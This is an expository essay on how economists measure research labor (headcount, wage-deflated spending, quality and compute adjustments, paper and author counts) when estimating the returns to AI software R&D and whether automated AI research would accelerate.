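# How research labor is measured in frontier AI: headcount, pay and quality adjustment

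## Why the count of researchers decides whether research productivity is rising or falling

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort behind it. Economists use this ratio to judge whether discoveries take more work than they used to. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) use it to ask whether AI research is getting harder, and how fast that research would go if AI systems did it themselves.

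Progress is usually measured by software efficiency, which is how much less computing a given level of AI performance needs than in an earlier year. If a 2025 model matches a 2024 model with a third of the computing, software efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Software efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

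Effort is harder to measure. It consists of labor and research compute, the computing power used for experiments. Labor is hard to count because a company's payroll mixes researchers with salespeople, and one researcher may get as much done as several others. AI systems also do a growing share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

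### Progress divided by effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) expresses long-run growth as the effective number of researchers (research spending divided by a wage) multiplied by their research productivity. In its best-known case, computer chips, doubling chip density on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because the pace of progress held steady, research productivity fell by the same factor. That estimate depends entirely on the increase in the number of researchers, so if the increase is overstated, the decline is overstated in the same proportion.

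This calculation measures progress as percentage growth, which not everyone accepts. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, from around 100 to around 150. Growth therefore slipped from 1.5% a year to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity, but their critics reply that the same effort kept adding the same number of bushels each year.

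The choice between absolute gains and percentage growth matters even more for software efficiency, because efficiency multiplies so quickly. A measure that goes from 1 to 3 to 9 gains 2 in the first year and 6 in the second. By the critics' standard, which counts absolute gains, AI researchers would look more productive each year unless their number at least tripled too. Studies of AI research nearly always use percentage growth, because they start from an equation that economists wrote in those terms.

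### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function: it gives the rate of progress from the research input and the level of technology already reached. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

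A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives its growth rate. I is the research input at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the general pace.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as a field advances. Each doubling of the technology level A divides the growth rate that a given input can produce by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can produce halves every time A doubles. If β is 0, the same team could sustain the same percentage growth forever. A negative β would mean that old discoveries make new ones easier to find.

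The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the growth rate responds when more people do research at once. Doubling the input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so if λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If λ is below 1, some of the extra work is wasted because teams run the same experiment or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found a fairly strong effect.

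For technology across the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4. With those values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68%, while doubling the level of technology cuts it to less than a fifth of its previous value.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. If input doubles and technology eventually quadruples, r is 2. The economy-wide values above give an r of about 0.3. The central estimates for AI software are much higher, between 1.2 and 1.9, though their margins of error are very wide.

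### Estimating r from two growth rates

There is a quick way to estimate r without knowing λ or β. Suppose technology and input both grow at steady percentage rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The drag from A^(−β) has to cancel the push from I^λ exactly, which requires

β × g_A = λ × g_I

and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

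r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. These studies usually report growth in natural logarithms, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year and 1.1 means tripling. If software efficiency grows at 1.1 a year and research input at 0.55, r is 2.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough work. It works well when input grows steadily and λ is reasonably large. It is unreliable when λ is small, because the growth rate of technology in the equation approaches its steady value at a rate of about λ × g_I. If input grows at 0.5 a year, half of any gap to that value closes in about 17 months when λ is 1, but in more than four and a half years when λ is 0.3. AI research as an industry has had few steady periods that long, so some of its measured growth may still reflect where the field started.

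Better methods need more detailed data than a single average growth rate, which is all that most fields of AI have. The equation has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so fitting it takes at least four measurements of A, and more if the measurements are noisy.

### Why r = 1 matters, and what it leaves open

r = 1 becomes a dividing line if AI systems do all the research. If the stock of computing stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input I rises in proportion to A. Substituting I = kA into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

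Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling arrives sooner. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is 0.5, and each doubling halves the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computing has physical limits.

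Automating research is therefore not enough by itself to accelerate progress. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. They also make a rough calculation for the present, when humans still do part of the work. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing, each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase is around 9% per point and rising.

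The threshold of r above 1 also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that thinking is the only input in the model. If testing ideas keeps taking large amounts of computing no matter how good the software becomes, an r above 1 overstates the case for an explosion. The measure of output, A, is also mismatched. The number of AI researchers follows exactly from A when A measures the computing needed to run a model, but the existing estimates for AI mostly use the computing needed to train one.

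Whether research productivity is falling is a separate question from the size of r, though the two are often confused. Productivity per unit of input is g_A divided by I. In steady growth, g_A stays constant while I keeps doubling, so productivity halves with every doubling of input, whatever the value of r. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some twenty times from the early 1970s to the 2010s, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. The ratio puts r at roughly 5, far above 1, even though economists cite chips as the textbook case of collapsing research productivity. The economy as a whole shows the same decline with an r of about 0.3. A fall in productivity means that ideas are getting harder to find or that researchers are duplicating each other's work, but it doesn't show whether λ is larger than β.

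The baseline level of research productivity, θ in Jones's equation, does not appear in r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a different model, that higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the process feeds on itself.

### Heads, hours and quality

Both calculations need the growth of research input. For the labor part of it, a useful split is

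labor input = headcount × hours per person × average quality

Headcount counts each person as one unit. Quality means productive ability, so a measure that adjusts for it may count one person as more or less than one unit. Because the three terms multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add.

Hours matter least over a long period. Moving from a 40-hour week to a 50-hour week adds a quarter to labor input, about a third of one doubling, and people can't repeat that increase many times. The average quality of researchers has no such limit, and it can change without any individual getting better or worse, because newcomers differ from the people already there. Economists call this a composition effect.

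An invented example shows how much the count of researchers matters. A field grows from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 over six years, while working hours stay the same. Software efficiency doubles every two years, so it grows at a constant rate and doubles three times.

| Average quality | Labor input at the end (1,000 at the start) | Fall in research productivity | r from the growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
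| Unchanged | 8,000 | eightfold | 1 |
| Halves | 4,000 | fourfold | 1.5 |
| Doubles | 16,000 | sixteenfold | 0.75 |

The rows assume the same technology and headcount but differ in how average researcher quality changed. If average quality fell, headcount overstates the growth of labor, so it makes the drop in productivity look too steep and r too low. If average quality rose, headcount understates the growth of labor, so the true drop is steeper and the true r is lower than headcount implies. In this example, the assumption about quality also determines whether the estimate of r is above or below 1.

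Adjusting for researcher quality would not reverse the fall in productivity unless average quality had dropped more than eightfold, which is hard to believe. The adjustment can change the direction when progress speeds up at about the same rate as hiring. Suppose headcount and the rate of progress both double, so that productivity per researcher is flat. After adjusting for quality, productivity rises 11% if average quality fell by 10%, and falls 9% if average quality improved by 10%.

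Errors in the count distort the productivity trend and r only if they change over time as a proportion of the true count. A count that misses half of all researchers every year still gives the right growth rate, so the trend and r are also right. But if the share it misses rises from a tenth to a half, the count understates growth and makes both wrong.

Falling researcher quality is also easy to confuse with a low λ, since in both cases doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. A low λ means that researchers get in each other's way even if they are all equally able, while falling quality means that those who join later are less able. An analyst who has only a headcount will combine both effects in one exponent.

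The difference could matter a good deal for a forecast about AI researchers. A thousand more copies of one AI system would duplicate each other's work, perhaps badly, but the last copy would be as able as the first. If hiring more human researchers brought weak returns partly because later hires were less able, that part of the weakness should not apply to AI copies, and the quality-adjusted r is the better guide.

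### Whose work belongs in the count

The example so far has assumed that everyone agrees on who is in the field, but Erdil and colleagues argue that the right research input is often unknown. In their chess example, someone explaining progress in the best engines could count either the people working on those engines or every researcher in the world who works on game-playing programs. Both counts are defensible, but in a young field they give very different answers because the narrow group starts from almost nothing and grows much faster.

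AI companies pose the same problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that language models commonly use "residual connections" (shortcuts between the layers of a network), an idea that owes a great deal to computer vision research. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who did that work, and counting only company staff leaves out the academics whose papers the staff read.

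Suppose the 8,000 researchers in the example all work at AI companies, while the number of academics outside them grew from 10,000 to 20,000. Total research input then rose from 11,000 to 28,000, so productivity fell by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 8, and r is 2.2 instead of 1. If only a tenth of the academic work is relevant to language models, the total rises from 2,000 to 10,000, and r is 1.3. Ho and Whitfill expect that counting academics would raise r in practice too, since academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies. They also give a reason to keep the correction small, which is that outside ideas may be of little use if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models.

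Leaving out research compute can cause the opposite error. Computing and software advanced together over the years the estimates cover, so an analyst who counts only people may credit them with gains that came from more computing. Chan and colleagues note that this would make r look higher than it would be if computing stood still.

Measuring research labor by spending can overstate its growth. When a field is already large, part of a budget increase goes to higher pay for the same people, so doubling the budget does not double the research. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but, as Erdil and colleagues note, the next researcher hired may still be less productive than the average one.

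Bloom and colleagues had the same problem and dropped cases because of it. They had a good, long data series on the falling price of light, but that price fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not tell whose research to count.

Erdil and colleagues tried choosing among the counts by how well each explains the record of progress, and came away pessimistic about this approach. A research input should at least explain progress better than an equation with λ set to zero, in which the amount of research makes no difference. They report that often no available count passes that test.

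## Research spending divided by a wage: Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb

Counting money instead of people avoids some of these arguments over who belongs in a field. Bloom and colleagues count "effective researchers", meaning the number of skilled workers that a year's research spending could have hired if all of it had gone to wages.

### From a budget to a number of researchers

For the US economy, the spending figure is the national accounts' measure of investment in "intellectual property products", a wider category than research and development (R&D). Erdil and colleagues describe the wage as the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, from a government survey of households.

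Clancy works through an example in constant dollars. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of each budget goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but spends four times as much on equipment and materials per scientist in 2000.

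A growing economy gives each scientist better equipment, and Bloom and colleagues treat this as a normal part of growth. If they had adjusted spending only for inflation, research in Clancy's industry would seem to have quadrupled. A headcount would have stayed flat, as spending divided by the wage does, but it would badly understate research at a laboratory that replaced half its staff with machines.

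In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also divide research spending by GDP per person, instead of a wage, as a check. The result equals population multiplied by the share of GDP that goes to research, so the count rises only if the country has more people or puts a larger share of its income into research.

Spending is also easier to find than headcounts. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues started from the R&D budgets of more than 35 companies. Intel works mostly on chips, but IBM and Toshiba make many other things. One version of the count therefore includes all of Intel's budget but only part of IBM's, in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Another version applies the patent share to every company. An equivalent headcount would require knowing which IBM employees worked on chips in 1975.

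### What the count gave for chips and for the US economy

The more than 18-fold rise in researchers behind Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip density) is in effective researchers, meaning research spending divided by a wage. That spending includes test equipment and materials, so if equipment took a growing share of companies' research budgets, the number of people rose by less than the number of effective researchers.

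For the whole US economy, effective researchers have increased about 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth in total factor productivity (TFP) did not speed up to match. TFP is the measure of progress here, and it is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Assuming a λ of 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value, the economy needs nearly nine times the research input to double its technology.

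Dividing TFP growth by growth in research input gives a similar answer. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27.

Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI also refitted the equation to the same data, using a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations in TFP and does not fix λ in advance. Their best fit put r at 0.245. To gauge the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data. In six, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding those six, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056.

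An r of 0.25 is a little over one standard error below the published 0.32, so the two estimates don't really conflict. The difference still matters in practice, because at 0.25 research input must rise about 16-fold to double technology, a larger increase than at 0.32.

The data used in the refit also make it almost impossible to separate the effect of more researchers (λ) from the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β), because TFP and research input both rose fairly smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that for this purpose the 67 annual figures carry about as much information as three independent ones. They could not rule out a λ of zero, so the effective-researcher measure fails their basic test for a research input.

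The estimates of r depend on the assumption that research affects technology, which few people doubt but these data can't establish. Anyone who accepts that λ is well above zero and that effective researchers are the right input can use an r of 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy.

### What the wage corrects

Dividing research spending by a wage removes the general rise in pay and can also adjust for ability. If a researcher earns twice as much as the average college graduate and gets twice as much done, dividing her salary by the average graduate's wage correctly counts her as two effective researchers.

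Dividing research spending by a wage measures research labor accurately only when pay is proportional to productivity. Suppose an AI company employs 100 researchers at $600,000 each while the average college-educated man earns $100,000. The calculation gives 600 effective researchers. Then a rival tries to hire the researchers away, and their pay doubles. The average wage barely changes, because AI researchers are a tiny part of all college-educated men. The calculation now gives 1,200 effective researchers, although the same 100 people are doing the same work.

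The divisor has a composition effect of its own. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, and average graduate pay would then have grown more slowly than pay for a graduate of fixed ability. Dividing by a wage that grows too slowly makes effective researchers grow too fast, which exaggerates the fall in research productivity. (Whether researchers themselves became less able on average is a separate question.)

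Bloom and colleagues checked how much this could matter by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth and, separately, by dividing by GDP per person instead of the wage. The values of r and the last column below follow from their estimates of β, with λ set to 1.

| Divisor for US research spending | β | r | Input needed to double technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of college-educated men | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times |
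| The same, growing one point a year faster | 2.5 | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| GDP per person | 2.6 | 0.38 | 6.1 times |

With either alternative divisor, research productivity still fell in 17 of the 18 series in the appendix, and the one exception was a measure of cotton research. The size of the fall is less certain, because a small error in wage growth compounds over several decades. With the extra percentage point of wage growth, research productivity in chips fell by 5.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, or about 12-fold in total instead of 18-fold.

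### When most of the budget is computing

The larger problem for AI, whatever wage is used, is that the method counts spending on machines as if it paid for more researchers. The table shows a hypothetical AI company that pays each researcher $200,000, the same wage used as the divisor.

| | First year | Third year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 150 | 300 | 2 times |
| Spending on researchers | $30 million | $60 million | 2 times |
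| Spending on research compute | $70 million | $280 million | 4 times |
| Total research spending | $100 million | $340 million | 3.4 times |
| Effective researchers | 500 | 1,700 | 3.4 times |

In the first year computing takes 70% of the budget, so 350 of the 500 effective researchers represent spending on computing. The rise in computing's share to 82% by the third year distorts the estimate of growth. If the share had stayed at 70%, total spending would have doubled along with the staff, and so would the number of effective researchers.

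Suppose the company's software efficiency triples over the same period. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labor gives an r of about 1.6 with the headcount and 0.9 with effective researchers, so the choice of measure determines whether r is above or below the threshold of 1.

Headcount is an incomplete measure here because it ignores the extra computing. Total spending is a reasonable input for judging whether AI progress is getting more expensive, but it can't show what would happen if AI systems multiplied the labor while the stock of chips stayed fixed. That question requires separate figures for people and computing.

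A wage is also the wrong price to use for computing. If chips became twice as cost-effective between the first year and the third, the company's $280 million would buy eight times as much computing as its original $70 million did. The number of effective researchers would rise only fourfold, because wages did not fall. The method therefore overstates the growth in people and can understate the growth in computing.

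Combining spending on people and equipment seems to have distorted the measure much less for the US economy as a whole. The appendix by Bloom and colleagues also plots the number of American researchers in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. That series looks very similar to the one built from spending.

### Research capital as a separate input

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, argue that equipment should be a separate term in the equation, even for the whole economy. They define research capital as the stock of laboratories, instruments and computers built up by past investment. To estimate that stock for the United States, they added each year's new investment and subtracted 15% of the existing stock for wear and obsolescence.

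Between 1968 and 2019, the number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year, effective researchers (research spending divided by a research wage) by 2.45% and research capital by 3.4%. Over the whole period, the number of researchers rose about 2.9-fold, effective researchers about 3.5-fold and research capital more than fivefold.

Their figure for effective researchers also grew less than half as fast as the 5.15% a year in the series that Erdil and colleagues used. The two series cover different periods and use different categories of spending and different wages. At a given rate of technological progress, halving the growth of the input doubles r, so these choices matter more than the gap between 0.25 and 0.32.

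Bloom and colleagues have a partial answer, since their spending figure already includes equipment. But adding equipment to wages treats a dollar of one as a perfect substitute for a dollar of the other. Growiec and colleagues tested this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8, whereas perfect substitutes would have an infinite elasticity. At 0.75, if researchers become 10% more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories end up with about 7.5% more equipment per researcher.

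Any elasticity below 1 means that production requires both inputs. If a laboratory starts with equal weight on people and equipment and has an elasticity of 0.75, increasing its researchers tenfold with the same equipment would raise its output to about 2.5 times the starting level. Adding more researchers could never raise it above eight times that level. AI research may not have the same elasticity as the whole American economy, but any elasticity below 1 would cap what extra AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

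Growiec and colleagues find no long-run decline in the productivity of research after accounting for capital. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find and that researchers are short of the equipment they need. This shortage depends on their model's estimates of how productive each input is, including a rise of about 1% a year in the productivity of research labor. In the raw figures, capital grew faster than the number of researchers.

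Their conclusion also depends heavily on how they measure output. They mainly use the number of new patent applications, while Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth in TFP. The next table uses their averages, leaves out research capital, and shows how research productivity changed each year.

| Measure of research output | Per researcher | Per effective researcher |
|---|---|---|
| New patent applications | +1.1% | +0.7% |
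| New applications relative to patents in force | −1.3% | −1.6% |

Replacing a headcount with effective researchers changes the trend by about a third of a percentage point a year, while replacing new patents with proportional growth in patents changes it by about 2.4 points and reverses its direction. The corn dispute was also about whether to measure absolute or percentage gains. However, Growiec and colleagues report that their results largely hold when they use TFP growth or a count of breakthrough patents instead.

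### Whether the measure of output is to blame

Critics of the original finding have mostly attacked its measures of progress. TFP can change for reasons that have little to do with research. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from sales shifting toward companies with high profit margins. Chip density is a narrow measure, and Clancy cites the objection that engineers have also improved chips in other ways, such as energy efficiency.

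Clancy also describes a broader complaint from Guzey and Rischel that progress consists mainly of new kinds of technology. For example, breeding a faster horse may get harder every year, but people invented the car. Bloom and colleagues can reply that some of their cases measure results that any new technology could improve. Medicine moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, and saving a year of life still took more and more research. For these medical cases, they measured research by counting publications and clinical trials, so the result does not depend on dividing spending by a wage.

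Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, ask separately whether research still produces ideas at the old rate and whether ideas still produce growth. They link US Census records on companies to patents from 1977 to 2021. At first sight, the data show the familiar pattern, as research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

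Patents per dollar of research spending nevertheless rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which helps explain why earlier studies of those companies found a decline. Fort and colleagues also estimated how a company's patenting responds to changes in its own research spending. Doubling that spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the mid-2010s (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48).

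Census surveys of research spending concentrate on large manufacturers, so Fort and colleagues also checked their results using payroll, first at research laboratories and then at a wider group of professional and management offices. Payroll is closer to a count of labor because it leaves out equipment, but using it still assumes that pay follows productivity. The response of patents to research was flat or rising with these measures as well.

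The link from patents to growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. Fort and colleagues attribute the disappointing growth since about 2002 to other factors that affected companies generally, possibly including fewer benefits from other companies' ideas. They object to inferring β from output growth because this assumes that ideas turn into growth at a fixed rate; some value of β will fit any data.

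They acknowledge that their estimates are not causal and that many ideas never become patents. Patents per dollar can also rise while percentage growth per researcher falls. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), while percentage growth per researcher is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas doubles, each researcher produces 41% more new ideas, but growth per researcher falls by 29%. So if patents are a fair count of ideas, the results from Fort and colleagues are evidence against a β above 1 for patents, but they are compatible with a smaller positive β, which would still mean that steady percentage growth needs ever more research. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 can't be used as the β for patents, because it describes TFP and the stock of patents grows at a different rate.

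## Counting papers and authors: the estimates by Epoch AI and Forethought

Another way to measure research input is to count the people listed as authors on published papers. Unlike a research budget, this count measures people separately from the computing they use. It also covers both universities and companies, as long as they publish.

Three studies estimate r for AI software from such records. Erdil and colleagues counted authors, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) built on their results. Ho and Whitfill then repeated the estimate, counting papers instead of authors, and added language models.

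### Authors in four fields of software

Erdil and colleagues took their counts from OpenAlex, a public database that tags research papers with subject codes. For computer vision they counted everyone with a paper tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers). Each of the other three fields had a single code:

- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error;
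- SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true;
- linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

Each author counts once, however many papers they wrote. The table compares growth in the number of authors with growth in software efficiency. The doubling times for authors follow from the growth ratios that Erdil and colleagues report.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r from the growth ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
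|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. That result depends on a weak estimate of progress, because Erdil and colleagues had no measured growth rate for SAT solvers. They had only a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, so they assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips.

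The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a program needs to learn a game, not how much computing power it needs. Forethought cites a doubling time of 10 to 18 months, depending on the level of play. If authors doubled every 18 months, the growth ratio gives an r of 1.0 to 1.8.

### Fitting the equation to one growth rate

Erdil and colleagues had one average growth rate of efficiency for each field, but the idea production function has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, so many combinations of values fit that rate perfectly. Steady progress and fast progress that later slowed can produce the same gain over ten years, yet they imply different values of β.

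Bayesian inference can still produce an estimate. It starts from a wide range of possible values, known as a prior, and gives more weight to the values that make the observed data likely. This requires an equation that assigns a probability to each outcome, so Erdil and colleagues added a random term to Jones's equation:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

Here dW is a random shock and σ sets its typical size. The exponents in the random term are half as large because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If more research makes expected progress four times as fast, the random variation only doubles.

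The priors for λ and β were deliberately vague, each with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. This put r between 0.027 and 37.5. The fitting program then drew many combinations of values, favoring those that made the observed progress likely given the number of authors. For computer vision, this narrowed the interval for r to between 0.82 and 2.42.

One number could narrow the range that much because Erdil and colleagues also made an assumption about the starting pace of progress. They centered that pace on r times the growth rate of the number of authors, which is the pace the equation can sustain, because steady growth in both input and output is common across many fields. But this choice also pulls the estimate toward the simple growth ratio, and the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are indeed close to that ratio.

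The Bayesian method therefore mostly adds a margin of error to the naive method. This margin is useful, but it assumes that the equation is right and that the number of authors is the right input. A single growth rate isn't enough to test either assumption.

The separate estimates of λ are also hard to believe. Their medians range from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

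### What the chess data add

Computer chess has much better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, measure how many rating points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted those points into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling. This gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, enough to estimate λ and β without a prior.

They measured the input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes to the engine. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is a little over one standard error away, so the data don't rule it out.

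For Stockfish, the naive method gives almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. This ratio is too high because progress had not settled at a steady rate. If tests kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19% a year, but with λ as low as 0.39 this would take many years.

There is only one growth rate for computer vision, which isn't enough to tell whether the field's ratio of 1.45 has the same problem. If the ratio overstates r by the same factor as in chess, the true value is about 0.5. The ratio could also understate r, if progress in computer vision was still below its steady rate.

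Unlike effective researchers in the US economy, the chess tests pass the basic check for a research input. Erdil and colleagues reject a λ of zero, with a p-value of 0.004. They also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the version that included the number of tests as under the version that left it out. This is still fairly weak evidence that testing drives progress, because developers may run more tests when they already have a promising idea.

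Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the four other fields because the chess data is better, and treats the result as weak evidence against accelerating progress. Forethought gives chess less weight because the chess algorithms don't rely on deep learning. That objection is weaker for the later years, since the engine's most visible jump, in 2020, came from adding a small neural network.

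A bigger problem for measuring labor is that each test is an experiment, and one developer can run many experiments if enough computing is available. If tests per developer rose over the decade, the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, and r for labor is probably higher than 0.83.

### Forethought's range of 1 to 4

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research (all the work ever done in a field). This definition matches Jones's if λ is 1 and research has grown exponentially for a long time.

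For image recognition, Forethought uses the computer vision estimate of 1.4 from Erdil and colleagues. It notes that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the period but does not adjust for this. The adjustment would be modest because the field grew so fast. The number of authors doubled every 13 months, so it rose almost 600-fold in ten years. If the average author had become half as productive, labor would still have risen almost 300-fold, and the growth ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.45.

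Changing the measure of progress makes a bigger difference. Forethought also cites an OpenAI estimate that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 9 months. If the number of authors also doubled every 13 months in those years, r is about 0.8. OpenAI estimated that the efficiency of running such systems, which is more relevant to a feedback loop, doubled every 15 months. That gives an r of about 0.9.

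As an outside check, Forethought looks at algorithms of all kinds. On problems with very large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. To estimate growth in the number of people working on algorithms, Forethought uses American employment in computer programming, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which rose about 25-fold at the bachelor's level and about 20-fold at the master's level. Forethought summarizes these increases as growth of around 7% a year and gets an r of about 4.

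If all growth is measured in logarithms, the employment series alone gives an r of 4.4 and the bachelor's degree series alone gives 3.4. The larger uncertainty is whether programmers are a reasonable stand-in for researchers, since most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm. If the number of researchers grew faster than the number of programmers, the estimate of 4 is too high. Forethought advises particular caution with this estimate.

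Forethought then raises its estimates because gains in training efficiency are only part of the progress in AI software. Companies also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Anthropic informally estimated that such methods were equivalent to tripling the computing power used in training each year, about equal to the 2.8-fold annual gain from better training algorithms. Because the two gains multiply, counting both would roughly double the growth rate of output, and so double r. Forethought suggests that new capabilities could plausibly double r again.

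Forethought's best guess for r after these adjustments is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. The numerator now covers more kinds of progress, but the count of researchers is unchanged. Many researchers who work on fine-tuning and prompting methods would not appear in a count of computer vision authors. If their number grew faster than the number of authors already counted, including their results without counting them makes r too high.

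The pace of progress would differ greatly across this range. Forethought works through a case in which AI systems have taken over all research and software first doubles in one month. If r is 3, the next doubling takes 19 days and each later one is shorter. If r is 0.7, slightly below the chess estimate, the next doubling takes 41 days and progress keeps slowing, though software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

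### From authors to papers

Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method but counted papers, which they selected by OpenAlex subject code. Language model papers needed the codes for both deep learning (C108583219) and natural language processing (C204321447). Computer vision papers needed the codes for both deep learning and computer vision (C31972630). Reinforcement learning papers needed only one code (C97541855).

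The median r is above 1 in all three fields. It is highest for language models, where the whole 90% interval is also above 1. This fits Forethought's report of an unpublished Epoch AI analysis, which suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for computer vision. If papers are a good measure of input, language models, the most relevant field, also give the strongest evidence for accelerating progress.

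Like the earlier estimates, these assume that software improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is quite weak. They note that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

They also use the number of papers as a proxy for all research input, including computing. An r above 1 measured this way applies when people and computing grow together. If AI systems multiplied the labor while computing stayed fixed, total input would grow more slowly.

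To see how much this matters, Ho and Whitfill assume that research input is L^(1−ε) × K^ε, where L is labor and K is research compute. They set ε to about two-thirds, based on computing's share of OpenAI's research costs. Labor's exponent is then one-third, so doubling labor alone raises research input by only 26%. The r relevant to a feedback loop is therefore a third of the measured r, and under these assumptions all their estimates fall below 1.

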